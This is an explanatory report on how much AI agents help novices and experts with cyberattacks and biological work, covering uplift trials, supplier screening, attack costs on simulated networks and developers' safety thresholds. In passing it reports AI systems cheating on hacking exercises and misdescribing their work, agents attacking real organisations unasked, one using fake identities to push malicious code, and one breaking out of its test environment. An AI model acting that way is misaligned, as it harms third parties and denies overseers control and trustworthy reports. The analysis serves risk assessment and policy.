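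The model did better in the laboratory than it had in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect this was because it hadn't always checked its programs thoroughly in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a human assistant kept sending it the errors until the program ran. The assistant had to be persistent but didn't have to correct the model's biology, much like the researcher who plugged a laptop into Anthropic's robot dog and let the agent write the code.

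Three successes are weak evidence of reliability. A system that works 40% of the time would succeed three times in a row in about 6% of such experiments. The robot also did only one step. The materials came in a kit, and checking the result required further laboratory work, including growing bacteria and having the DNA sequenced. SecureBio says that AI is not yet automating the whole process from design to assembled DNA.

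Righetti and colleagues cite early cases of more ambitious systems, in which AI directs the experiments and people carry them out. They treat full automation of bench work as a future possibility. Having other people do the bench work could substitute for the user's own skill, as a robot could, provided that those people are competent and willing.

### What money can buy, and what suppliers check

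Someone who can't do bench work could try to pay a contract research company, a cloud laboratory or a technician to do it. The project would then depend less on that person's own laboratory skill, but it would still depend on the skill of whoever did the work. The tests above didn't include these options, so they don't measure how often a novice with an agent and a large budget would succeed.

An agent could plausibly help buy materials, since comparing products and placing orders are computer work, but knowing what to order is harder. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. The trial used 2025 chatbots, and the materials came from the laboratory's own stock, so no supplier asked who the customer was.

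Real suppliers may check both the order and the customer. Companies that make DNA to order commonly compare the requested sequence with databases of known dangerous sequences. They may also verify the customer's identity and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy. A cloud laboratory or contract research company can review the proposed work before accepting it, and its staff may recognise a worrying project even if the customer doesn't explain it.

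These checks make success also depend on the user's credentials. A biologist with a university post can show an employer, an address and a history of similar orders, whereas a novice may have none of these. An agent can supply knowledge that the novice lacks, but it can't make the novice a member of a real research institution. Greater autonomy could therefore make success depend less on the user's scientific skill, but no less on their credentials. The checks are less useful against a trained insider, who already has both.

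Righetti and colleagues recommend mandatory DNA screening and oversight of cloud laboratories for a similar reason. They think it will be harder for agents to get past checks at the point where digital work becomes physical than to undo safeguards built into software. Their weekend experiment is an example of undoing software safeguards.

How well the checks work depends on how many suppliers apply them, and in the United States they have been voluntary. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify their customers. NTI adds that analysts worry about the bill's reliance on matching known sequences, because AI may soon be able to design harmful agents that don't resemble them. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded screening software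 can catch some sequences that AI has altered, but that suppliers will have to keep updating it.

Trying again after a failure is also harder in biology than in hacking. An agent that fails to break into one website can easily move on to the next, but a failed experiment uses up materials and often days of work. Replacing some of those materials requires another order, which a supplier can refuse.

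## What does the user still contribute?

Even if an agent does all the technical work, the user still has to choose a goal the agent can reach, put it into words, get access to a capable model, cover the costs, notice when the agent has failed and try again. A person with only a motive and some money might manage all of this, or might get stuck at several points. Most of the evidence comes from people who use agents for ordinary work, so it applies only partly to misuse.

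### Choosing a goal and stating it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

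These shares describe what people did, which may be more than they needed to do. Someone who builds software for work usually has particular requirements, while a criminal who will accept any victim, like the hacker whose agents tried more than 1,200 websites, has few. Choosing a feasible task matters more to an attacker who wants one particular target, because a novice may pick something no current agent can do and spend money on it without learning why it failed.

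Tests of agents tend to hide this contribution, because the testers choose the goal. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the agents received only an objective. But the objective specified exactly which administrator account to compromise, and the testers who wrote it clearly understood corporate networks. A layperson might have asked for "the research files". The agents might have done just as well with that request, but AISI didn't measure how much they would help a human attacker.

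In *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) studied how much the wording of instructions matters when everyone wants the same thing. They asked people to write instructions for agents that would bargain over a used car. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so each deal had $4,000 to divide. Participants earned more if their agents won more of it, and they could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. If agents erased the differences between users, results would vary only because of randomness in the model's output.

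*Agentic Interactions* found that when people instructed AI agents to bargain for them, results varied at least as much as when people bargained with each other directly. Participants' personal characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, although the agents had no information about those characteristics. A numerical representation of the instructions explained 63%. Using better models made little difference. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency".

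The 63% includes every difference in the instructions, whether or not it reflects skill. Bargaining also pits two sets of instructions against each other, so one side's gain is the other's loss. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) summarises a larger competition, with more than 180,000 negotiations, in which warmer agents did better on all the main measures and dominant ones claimed more of the money. This kind of skill might help with fraud, where the agent has to persuade someone, but probably less with breaking into a server.

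By contrast, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered more than instructions to bargain aggressively. Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Those instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold, or on its price after adjusting for the seller's asking price. In markets that mixed two models, people with Claude Opus 4.5 completed about two more deals than people with the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12.

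Anthropic acknowledges that its results are somewhat in tension with those of Imas and colleagues, possibly because participants in the car experiment wrote their own instructions. In *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes, and the researchers used the answers to set up the agent. If a good interviewer can make up for a person's poor writing, skill at instructing agents may matter much less once agents ask the right questions. But *Project Deal* had only 69 volunteers from an AI company, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

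Users' requests still affected the results in *Project Deal*. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining set asking prices about $26 higher on average, which explained nearly all of the roughly $6 more their items sold for. An agent can improve the wording of a request more easily than it can know what the user would have settled for.

### Getting access to a capable model

AISI switched off the models' safeguards before the Zero Energy tests. The models might otherwise have refused the same objective from an ordinary customer. In the university hacking contest described earlier, refusals mostly affected people with little AI experience. Getting a capable model to cooperate can therefore take some skill, unless the user can find a model that doesn't refuse.

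Someone willing to wait can often find one. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that models with freely downloadable weights are four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on individual hacking tasks, but was about seven months behind on simulated networks.

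The developer can't withdraw such a model, but running it well requires suitable computers and a scaffold. A novice might need help with these, perhaps from another agent, or might use stolen access to somebody else's system.

### Noticing a false success and trying again

People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

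This might mean that experienced users know better when the agent needs help. Their habits may also have changed, because new users check each action beforehand and so have less reason to interrupt. The study didn't measure whether the interruptions improved the results.

Step-by-step approval probably contributes little in most cases. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are likely for safe, routine commands, but someone who approves nearly everything isn't adding much judgment.

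Judging the final result can matter much more, because agents' own accounts are unreliable. GTG-1002, the espionage group described earlier, had to deal with passwords that Claude had made up. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models AISI tested broke the rules of hacking exercises, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When AISI asked the models about this behaviour, they described it as wrong in fewer than half the cases. A user who relied on the agent's report might believe the agent had solved a task when it had only found a way around the task.

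With the same agent, a user who can check its results can be much more likely to succeed than one who can't. Suppose, as an invented example, that each run has a 30% chance of real success, a 20% chance of a false claim of success and a 50% chance of an admitted failure. Both users start another run after every admitted failure. The user who can't check stops at the first claim of success, which is true 60% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.5). The user who can check also starts another run after a false claim and, with enough money, almost always succeeds eventually. Checking therefore raises the chance of success by about 40 percentage points.

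For many hacking tasks, checking the result takes no expertise. A password, for example, either works or doesn't, and the agent can often try it. In the laboratory pilot at Los Alamos, by contrast, finding out whether participants had made the right product took a chemical test.

Novices also give up more easily. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, 19% of the novice sessions that ran into trouble failed without producing a line of code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' met Anthropic's strictest standard of success.

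Software can easily replace the user's patience, since a scaffold can restart a failed run automatically. Deciding to change the plan or abandon an unreachable goal is harder to automate.

### Does an agent replace skill or multiply it?

An agent replaces a skill if people with and without the skill do equally well once they use the agent. It multiplies a skill if the skill makes a bigger difference with the agent than without it. In the invented database example, the agent mostly replaced skill, because it cut the expert's lead over the novice from 69 percentage points to 8.

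Anthropic's Claude Code data suggest that coding skill and knowledge of the subject may contribute differently. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those run by people in software jobs reached verified success, compared with 29% of those run by people in other jobs. Verified success means that a classifier judged the session successful and found hard evidence for it, such as a passed test. Both groups improved over seven months, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

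Knowledge of the task had a stronger association with success. For example, Anthropic counts an accountant who has never used Python as an expert on a task if she tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce and catches a case it gets wrong. Novice sessions reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject was nearly as useful as mastery.

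The gap looks much smaller when partial success counts, with novices at least partly succeeding in 77% of sessions, compared with 91–92% for users rated intermediate or higher. The classifier inferred expertise from the same transcripts that Anthropic used to judge success. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a person might look like a novice partly because the session went badly. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type, value and subject, but that can't fully remove the problem.

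Experts also seemed to get more work out of each instruction. A typical expert prompt led to about 12 actions by Claude and a typical novice prompt to about five, a difference of 140%. The gap was smaller after Anthropic accounted for the type of work, the user's occupation, the model and other factors. Each step up its five-level scale of expertise was then associated with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41).

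Anthropic's figures don't show whether the agent multiplies expertise or replaces some of it, because nobody measured what the same people could do without the agent. Suppose novices succeed 15% of the time with the agent and experts 33%, a lead of 18 points. If their unaided success rates were 0% and 10%, the agent would have widened the experts' lead from 10 points to 18, multiplying their skill. If the unaided rates were 0% and 30%, it would have narrowed the lead from 30 points to 18, replacing some of that skill.

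Uplift trials could settle this, but few include experts. The laboratory trials described earlier recruited only novices, and OpenAI and RAND gave their more skilled participants chatbots rather than agents. Hack The Box's contest came closer to the test needed. Experienced teams gained more from agents than weaker teams did, but the contest wasn't a controlled trial.

Some of the value of subject knowledge should carry over to misuse, since an attacker who knows an industry may know which systems matter and which data would sell. But an agent that tries to break into a server can often check for itself whether it has succeeded, while an agent writing a script for an accountant needs her to say what the script should do. Evidence from ordinary office work may therefore overstate how much an attacker needs to know. It may also miss other skills attackers need, because office workers seldom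 have to hide from defenders, get around a refusal or turn stolen data into money.

### What money buys

Users with more money can buy a better model, more work on each attempt and more attempts. The cost of an attempt depends mainly on the number of tokens the model processes. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tests.

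For example, suppose each doubling of the token budget adds 5 points. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens is about 3.3 doublings, which adds about 17 points. Adding another 17 would take a billion tokens, so spending more keeps helping, but each further gain costs far more than the last.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% from raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million, which an operator can do without any particular technical skill. On a set of shorter hacking tasks, AISI found that agents solved about 8% of them only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those needed up to 50 million. A tester or an attacker with a smaller budget would have concluded that the model couldn't do those tasks.

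AISI has also measured how often agents complete whole attacks on simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In one range, The Last Ones, an agent has to steal data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones and reports budgets of up to 100 million tokens. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person about 20 hours.

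The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Neither range had active defenders, and the agents started with access to the network.

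An attacker who can keep trying after a failure cares about the average cost per success. If each attempt costs *c* and independently succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the average cost per success is *c*/*p*. A $50 run that succeeds 3 times in 10 therefore costs about $167 per success. For at least a 90% chance of success, an attacker would need to pay for seven runs, or $350.

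Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of *p*. If three succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. At $50 per run, the cost per success could be anywhere from $77 to $750.

The real runs cost more than $50. In *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, Bowley cites AISI's figure of about $80 for the best run of Opus 4.6 at 100 million tokens and says Mythos costs five times as much per token. A Mythos run that used all 100 million tokens would cost roughly $400. The table uses that estimate for The Last Ones and the median costs that Help Net Security reports for Zero Energy.

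| Model | Simulated network | Successes | Cost per run | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | About $400 | About $1,330 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | About $400 | About $670 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | $429 | About $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Every completed run | $168 | About $168 |

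The Mythos figures are probably somewhat high, because a run that succeeds early doesn't use the whole budget. Even so, the cost per success seems to have fallen considerably between April and December 2026, even though Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. However, a configuration mistake gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended. Zero Energy also had automated protection but no security staff. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports the British authorities' warning that the result doesn't show a model could evade a capable security team.

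Costs can be low on real systems too. One model found a five-step route to other users' data in AISI's own systems for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI says its engineers could understand the route but would have been unlikely to find it in a routine review.

More attempts help only if the agent has some chance of success. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, so paying for more runs might have achieved nothing. A better model would have solved the problem for a few hundred dollars. An attacker has to recognise whether more runs could work or whether they need a better model.

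If a novice can succeed at all, money can make up for missing skill. If novices succeed 15% of the time and experts 33%, and each run costs the same, a novice pays about 2.2 times as much per success. That is a small handicap when an attack costs a few hundred dollars. But this only works if the novice can recognise success and try again without getting caught.

### Did skill keep dangerous people out?

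If agents make skill easy to obtain, people with harmful motives who never learned the skill could become dangerous. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that acquiring a skill used to make people less likely to misuse it. Many virus researchers know how to make a biological weapon, and any bridge engineer knows where to place explosives. He says murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training for those professions also teaches a moral code.

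Even before AI, hacking tools had started to separate ability from skill. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and their expertise made the claim plausible. "Script kiddies" later attacked systems with programs they didn't understand. Schneier thinks AI gives the ability without the skill to many more people, who often don't belong to a professional community or feel bound by its rules. But he says current AI systems still work better when skilled attackers use them.

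Commenters on the essay suggested other explanations. One pointed out that qualifying as a doctor takes more than a decade, during which impulsive people tend to drop out and teachers can fail students who seem dangerous. Training might therefore select decent people as well as produce them. Either way, an agent would weaken the filter, because its user doesn't have to go through the training.

Another reader replied that anyone who wants to kill can already find a way, and that most people don't because treating each other well is usually more rewarding. If few people have the motive, giving everyone more ability creates fewer attackers than one would expect from the number of new users.

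Suppose a country has 50 million adults, 50 of whom want to commit a highly destructive act, and that one adult in 1,000 has the necessary skill. If skilled people are as likely as anyone else to have the motive, we would expect 0.05 people to have both. If training makes the motive ten times rarer, we would expect only 0.005. An agent that gave everyone the skill would raise the number with both to 50 in either case.

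So the filter that Schneier describes makes the relative increase larger, but the total stays limited because few people have the motive. If only one in ten of those 50 people could get access, check the results and keep going after a failure, five would remain. Five more people attacking websites would hardly matter, but even one person trying to start a pandemic could be catastrophic. Schneier and his critics don't offer data on how common these motives are, though the motive for theft is surely much more common than that for mass murder.

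Users may also lack the skill to act on what they learn. One reader noted that libraries already hold much information about poisons, which most people couldn't put into practice. An agent can remove that obstacle for computer work, but so far much less for laboratory work. The number of unskilled attackers may matter too, because a defence that stops one agent may not stop the next. The same model attacked the same simulated network ten times and got through three times. Another reader argued that a defence that stops one unskilled attacker will stop them all, but that assumes they all do the same thing.

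### Attacks that nobody asked for

In several incidents in 2026, agents attacked systems that nobody had told them to attack. During an evaluation, OpenAI's models tried to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Separately, AISI ran a single hacking exercise 122 times with several models and found that in 10 runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its misuse protections turned off, took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to win approval for it.

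The testers had asked for hacking, but only within the exercise. Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but this can't be treated as a general rate because all the runs used the same challenge. According to The Decoder, another model went outside its test environment after AISI mistakenly gave it an unsolvable task. It ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own testing systems. The people in charge therefore contributed to the attempt by choosing the goal and making a setup mistake, though they didn't do either out of a wish to cause harm.

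Neither "misuse" nor "uplift" describes these cases well, because nobody was attempting the harmful task. Researchers can still measure how often an agent causes harm when its user has asked for something else.

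## Do safety thresholds measure help to a person or what the AI can do alone?

They measure both, sometimes within a single threshold. AI developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two for each area of risk, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, and OpenAI must then also have safeguards in place while developing it. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

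The table paraphrases the thresholds for misuse. Each Critical threshold has two alternative conditions, and meeting either is enough.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to a person |
| Biology, Critical: expert help | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Help to a person |
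| Biology, Critical: full automation | Complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle for a regulated or new threat without human intervention, once connected to tools and equipment | The system alone |
| Cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Unclear |
| Cyber, Critical: unknown flaws | Find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention | The system alone |
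| Cyber, Critical: goal only | Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a high-level goal | The system alone |

In biology, a model that can do nothing by itself could still be Critical if it gives an expert enough help, so Critical doesn't simply mean "more autonomous than High".

### The novice and the year 2021

A threshold about help to novices requires a definition of a novice. OpenAI defines one as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", which is more than some uplift trials require. Some of the novices in Zhang and colleagues' biology study had studied English or film. People with relevant training might succeed more often without AI, or make better use of its advice, so the uplift measured in complete beginners could be higher or lower than the uplift for novices as OpenAI defines them.

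The threshold also needs a baseline, and OpenAI uses unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. In the earlier database example, a new agent's uplift for the novice fell from 79 percentage points to 5 once a free agent was available, but it would still be 79 against the 2021 baseline.

A fixed baseline stops developers from excusing each new model on the grounds that the previous one was nearly as dangerous. But it can greatly overstate how much one more release changes the risk, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to measure. It is also hard to reproduce in an experiment, because the internet now includes AI-written text and search engines with built-in AI.

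OpenAI considers other companies' models when it chooses safeguards. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI doesn't put a number on "meaningful" help, so reasonable people could disagree about whether raising novices' chance of success from 0.1% to 1% crosses the threshold.

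To test an AI against a threshold for what it can do alone, testers can give it a goal, tools and a target, then count its successes. They don't need novice users or a control group, but they still have to choose the scaffold and budget, which can greatly change the result.

Even for these thresholds, OpenAI considers who could already cause a harm when it decides which risks to track. It tracks a kind of harm only if existing tools, such as those of 2021, could not already produce it on the same scale, for the same cost or in the hands of the same attacker. It can then test the system without a human user.

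### Judging help to novices without novices

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company applied its biology threshold to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. It therefore gave the model four sets of questions about laboratory problems and compared the model's scores with experts'.

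| Test | Level that suggests High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published methods) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished methods) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the tacit knowledge test, the level is the score that the experts' most common answers would get. On the other tests, it is roughly the score that only one expert in five would beat.

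Astra passed the tacit knowledge test only because OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as successes. Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right, and counting the 16 it refused or left incomplete raised its score to 54. It would have reached 80% by answering at least 10 of those 16 correctly, which seems likely given how well it did on the rest, unless it tended to refuse the harder questions.

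OpenAI treated Astra as High as a precaution because the model passed three of the four tests. OpenAI also considered earlier laboratory uplift studies, and it says more such studies might change its conclusion. The four tests involve no novices. They show that the model often has expert knowledge, but a novice still has to get that knowledge out of the model and use it in the laboratory, which many participants in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues struggled to do.

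OpenAI's rules for testing probably widen this gap. Its testers try to estimate how much the relevant attacker could get from a model, using the best available scaffold and a version that almost never refuses. A skilled attacker might manage something similar, but a novice probably wouldn't. Still, OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit because somebody may later find a better scaffold. The same test can therefore overstate what novices get from a model today and understate what they will get once better tools are easy to download.

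### What counts as human intervention?

In Liu and colleagues' robot experiment, the human assistant intervened repeatedly, but only to pass on error messages. A system like this could meet the full-automation condition, once it covered the whole cycle, if "without human intervention" means without intervention by anyone with expertise. It could never meet the condition if the phrase rules out all human action.

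For misuse, the looser reading makes more sense, because almost anyone could copy an error message or approve a step, as in Feng and colleagues' example. The strict reading may be more useful for the risk that a model causes harm by itself, since there might be nobody to copy the message.

OpenAI's condition also assumes that someone has already connected the model to laboratory equipment. A model could meet this condition even if most people who wanted to misuse it had no access to such equipment.

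The tests for Critical in biology mostly concern design. One covers how small changes to a human protein affect its function, and Astra scored 0.40 on it, below OpenAI's provisional threshold of 0.60. Astra also fell short on the other three current tests, so OpenAI concluded that it was not Critical in biology. These results are evidence about whether a model could help an expert invent something new. They are much less informative about full automation, because that condition also covers *regulated* threats, which already exist. A system could meet it without inventing anything, but would have to complete the physical work.

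The two cyber conditions limit human help at different times. Suppose an expert writes a three-page brief telling an agent which part of a program is probably faulty and what kind of fault to look for, then leaves it to work overnight. The agent might meet the unknown-flaws condition because nobody intervenes during the work, even though it relied on the expert's brief. The goal-only condition rules out the brief, so it better reflects what an unskilled user could achieve.

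A model that met the goal-only condition could therefore also give novices large uplift. The reverse doesn't hold, because a chatbot might help a novice a lot but be unable to do anything alone.

### Why OpenAI placed Astra at Critical for cyber

OpenAI had connected cyber risk with autonomy well before Astra. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), the company said its models' hacking abilities had risen significantly, particularly as they became able to work alone for longer. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity.

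On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model at the Critical level. It quoted both cyber conditions but didn't specify which one Astra met. Its explanation closely follows the unknown-flaws condition. OpenAI says that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That phrase is weaker than "without human intervention", since a person could guide some of the steps.

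Some of the evidence came from automated tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The score is weak evidence of how well Astra would exploit unknown flaws, because the test provides a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of the flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and exploited a different one from memory instead.

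OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

The most relevant evidence came from expert-led assessments. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a well-protected operating system that together gave an ordinary user full control.

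This is strong evidence that Astra can do the technical work. It is less clear how much the experts contributed, because *Path to Astra* doesn't describe what they told the model or whether they chose where it should look. Whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems is also a matter of judgement, although both kinds of software are used almost everywhere. AISI's later attacks on a simulated company network are more relevant to the goal-only condition, though its testers did specify which account to take over.

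The Critical designation describes what Astra can do with the right access, not what an ordinary customer could do with it. OpenAI obtained the published results using a level of access it planned to give defenders, and it restricted the most advanced abilities at launch. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests designed to get around its cyber safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Uplift for someone without special access could therefore be far smaller than the Critical label suggests.

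A threshold about unaided action also covers harm that no user intends. OpenAI said its safeguards had to protect against both malicious users and Astra taking unauthorised action on its own. But the threshold measures what a model can do, and a more capable model may be less likely to act without authorisation. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack systems outside its task in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

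### Thresholds that leave the user out, or unclear

OpenAI's High threshold for cyber could describe either help to a person or what the AI can do alone. An agent that automates a whole attack might remove a bottleneck for an expert group that lacks time or a beginner who lacks skill, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't specify which. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses almost the same wording but adds that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

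A threshold based on uplift needs a different test from one based on what the AI can do alone. Researchers measuring uplift for a small organisation would need to know what it could do without the model and whether it employs any hackers, but they could test the model alone to find out whether it can automate an attack. A model might well be able to automate an attack yet offer little to an organisation that already had good tools.

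The same document, OpenAI's public summary of its safety framework under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, defines biological and cyber risks partly by lower barriers to entry for malicious actors and partly by a larger potential impact. Barriers to entry affect who can do harm, so measuring them requires comparing people with and without AI. The impact could grow if experts carried out larger attacks, even if beginners gained nothing.

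OpenAI also tracks autonomy separately. Its first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, had a category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI split in 2025. One of the resulting categories, Long-range Autonomy, covers a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI gave this category no High or Critical level of its own because it considered the threat too poorly understood.

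Anthropic says language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, but can now use computers and take many steps on their own. Its example of a dangerous ability is biological knowledge that could *assist* in creating weapons, which suggests help to a person, though an agent doing most of the work could plausibly count too. In version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for the production of new chemical or biological weapons to better match the threat it had in mind.

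OpenAI's thresholds may also change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the existing thresholds.

OpenAI's leaders have since proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they want to base these limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text) and other tests. Measuring perplexity involves no user, tools or target, so it can't by itself show how much a model helps a novice. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements that come from letting a model reason step by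 step.

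## How should studies with human participants change?

Researchers usually run uplift trials with two arms, one with an AI system and one without. A trial with only novices can show that an agent helps them, but showing whether it makes skill matter less requires experts too. Future trials should therefore include novices and experts, and give each group the same model as a chatbot and as an agent. Researchers can answer many of the other questions without recruiting participants, by testing agents working alone.

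### How many people does a trial need?

In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies. Of the 16 studies they discussed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms. The median study had 110 participants.

That is too few to detect many of the effects that chatbots might have. Suppose AI raises the success rate from 5% to 15%. Researchers conventionally accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power. Each arm then needs about

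n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. Here that is 7.85 × 0.175 ÷ 0.01, or 137, and a slightly more exact formula gives 140. A study of the median size, with 55 people in each arm, would have only about a 41% chance of detecting the effect.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. That takes about 230 people per arm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to avoiding false alarms and would allow only a 0.5% risk of one before claiming a new effect, which takes about 240 people per arm at 80% power. For decisions about severe misuse, Vaccaro and colleagues' priority seems better, although a false alarm can also do harm if it keeps a useful model from people who would never misuse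 it.

Studies need many more participants when success is rare. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning for the smallest effect that would matter, such as a fivefold increase in the success rate. At 95% power, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 80 people per arm. A rise from 1% to 5% takes about 470, and one from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about 4,900.

A capable agent largely removes this difficulty. If it raises novices' success rate from 1% to 80%, as in the invented database example, seven people in each arm are enough to detect the effect. But when nearly everyone succeeds with the agent, the trial reveals little about how its users differ. Detecting the difference between novices who succeed 80% of the time and experts who succeed 88% takes about 330 people in each group.

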